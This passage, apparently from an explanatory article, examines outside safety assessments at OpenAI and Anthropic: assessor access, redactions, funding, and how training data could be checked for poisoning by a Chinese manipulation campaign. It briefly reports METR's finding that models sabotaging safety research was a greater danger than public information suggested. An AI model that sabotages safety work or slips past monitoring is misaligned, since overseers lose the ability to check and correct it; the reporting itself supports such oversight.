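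OpenAI also gives outside evaluators narrower access than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to such access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

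The messages could matter as much as the data as evidence of poisoning, because if an engineer had noticed a suspicious cluster of reviews and removed it, the only record might be a conversation with a colleague.

### Would the public hear about it?

An assessor who found planted text would still have to get the finding published. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand the removal of certain kinds of confidential information, and it makes the final decision about what qualifies. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report on OpenAI but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

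METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first major report under Anthropic's programme. The assessors write that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

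That may still be better than relying on the company alone. An earlier METR review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what confidential access can add. 春夏冬 reports that METR concluded from the unredacted version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker, and the danger of models sabotaging safety research greater, than it would have assumed from public information. METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards.

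In these programmes, the AI company chooses the outside assessor and decides what it can inspect. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays another assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, but would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source exists yet.

Checking for poisoned data under such an arrangement could be fairly simple. Tang and colleagues have already collected more than 700,000 articles from accounts in the Chinese GEO network. An assessor with permission to search OpenAI's training data could count how many of these articles are in it and publish only the total, which would reveal no trade secrets and very little about other sources. The count would show whether text from a known manipulation campaign had got past OpenAI's filters, though not whether the articles had changed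 ChatGPT's answers.
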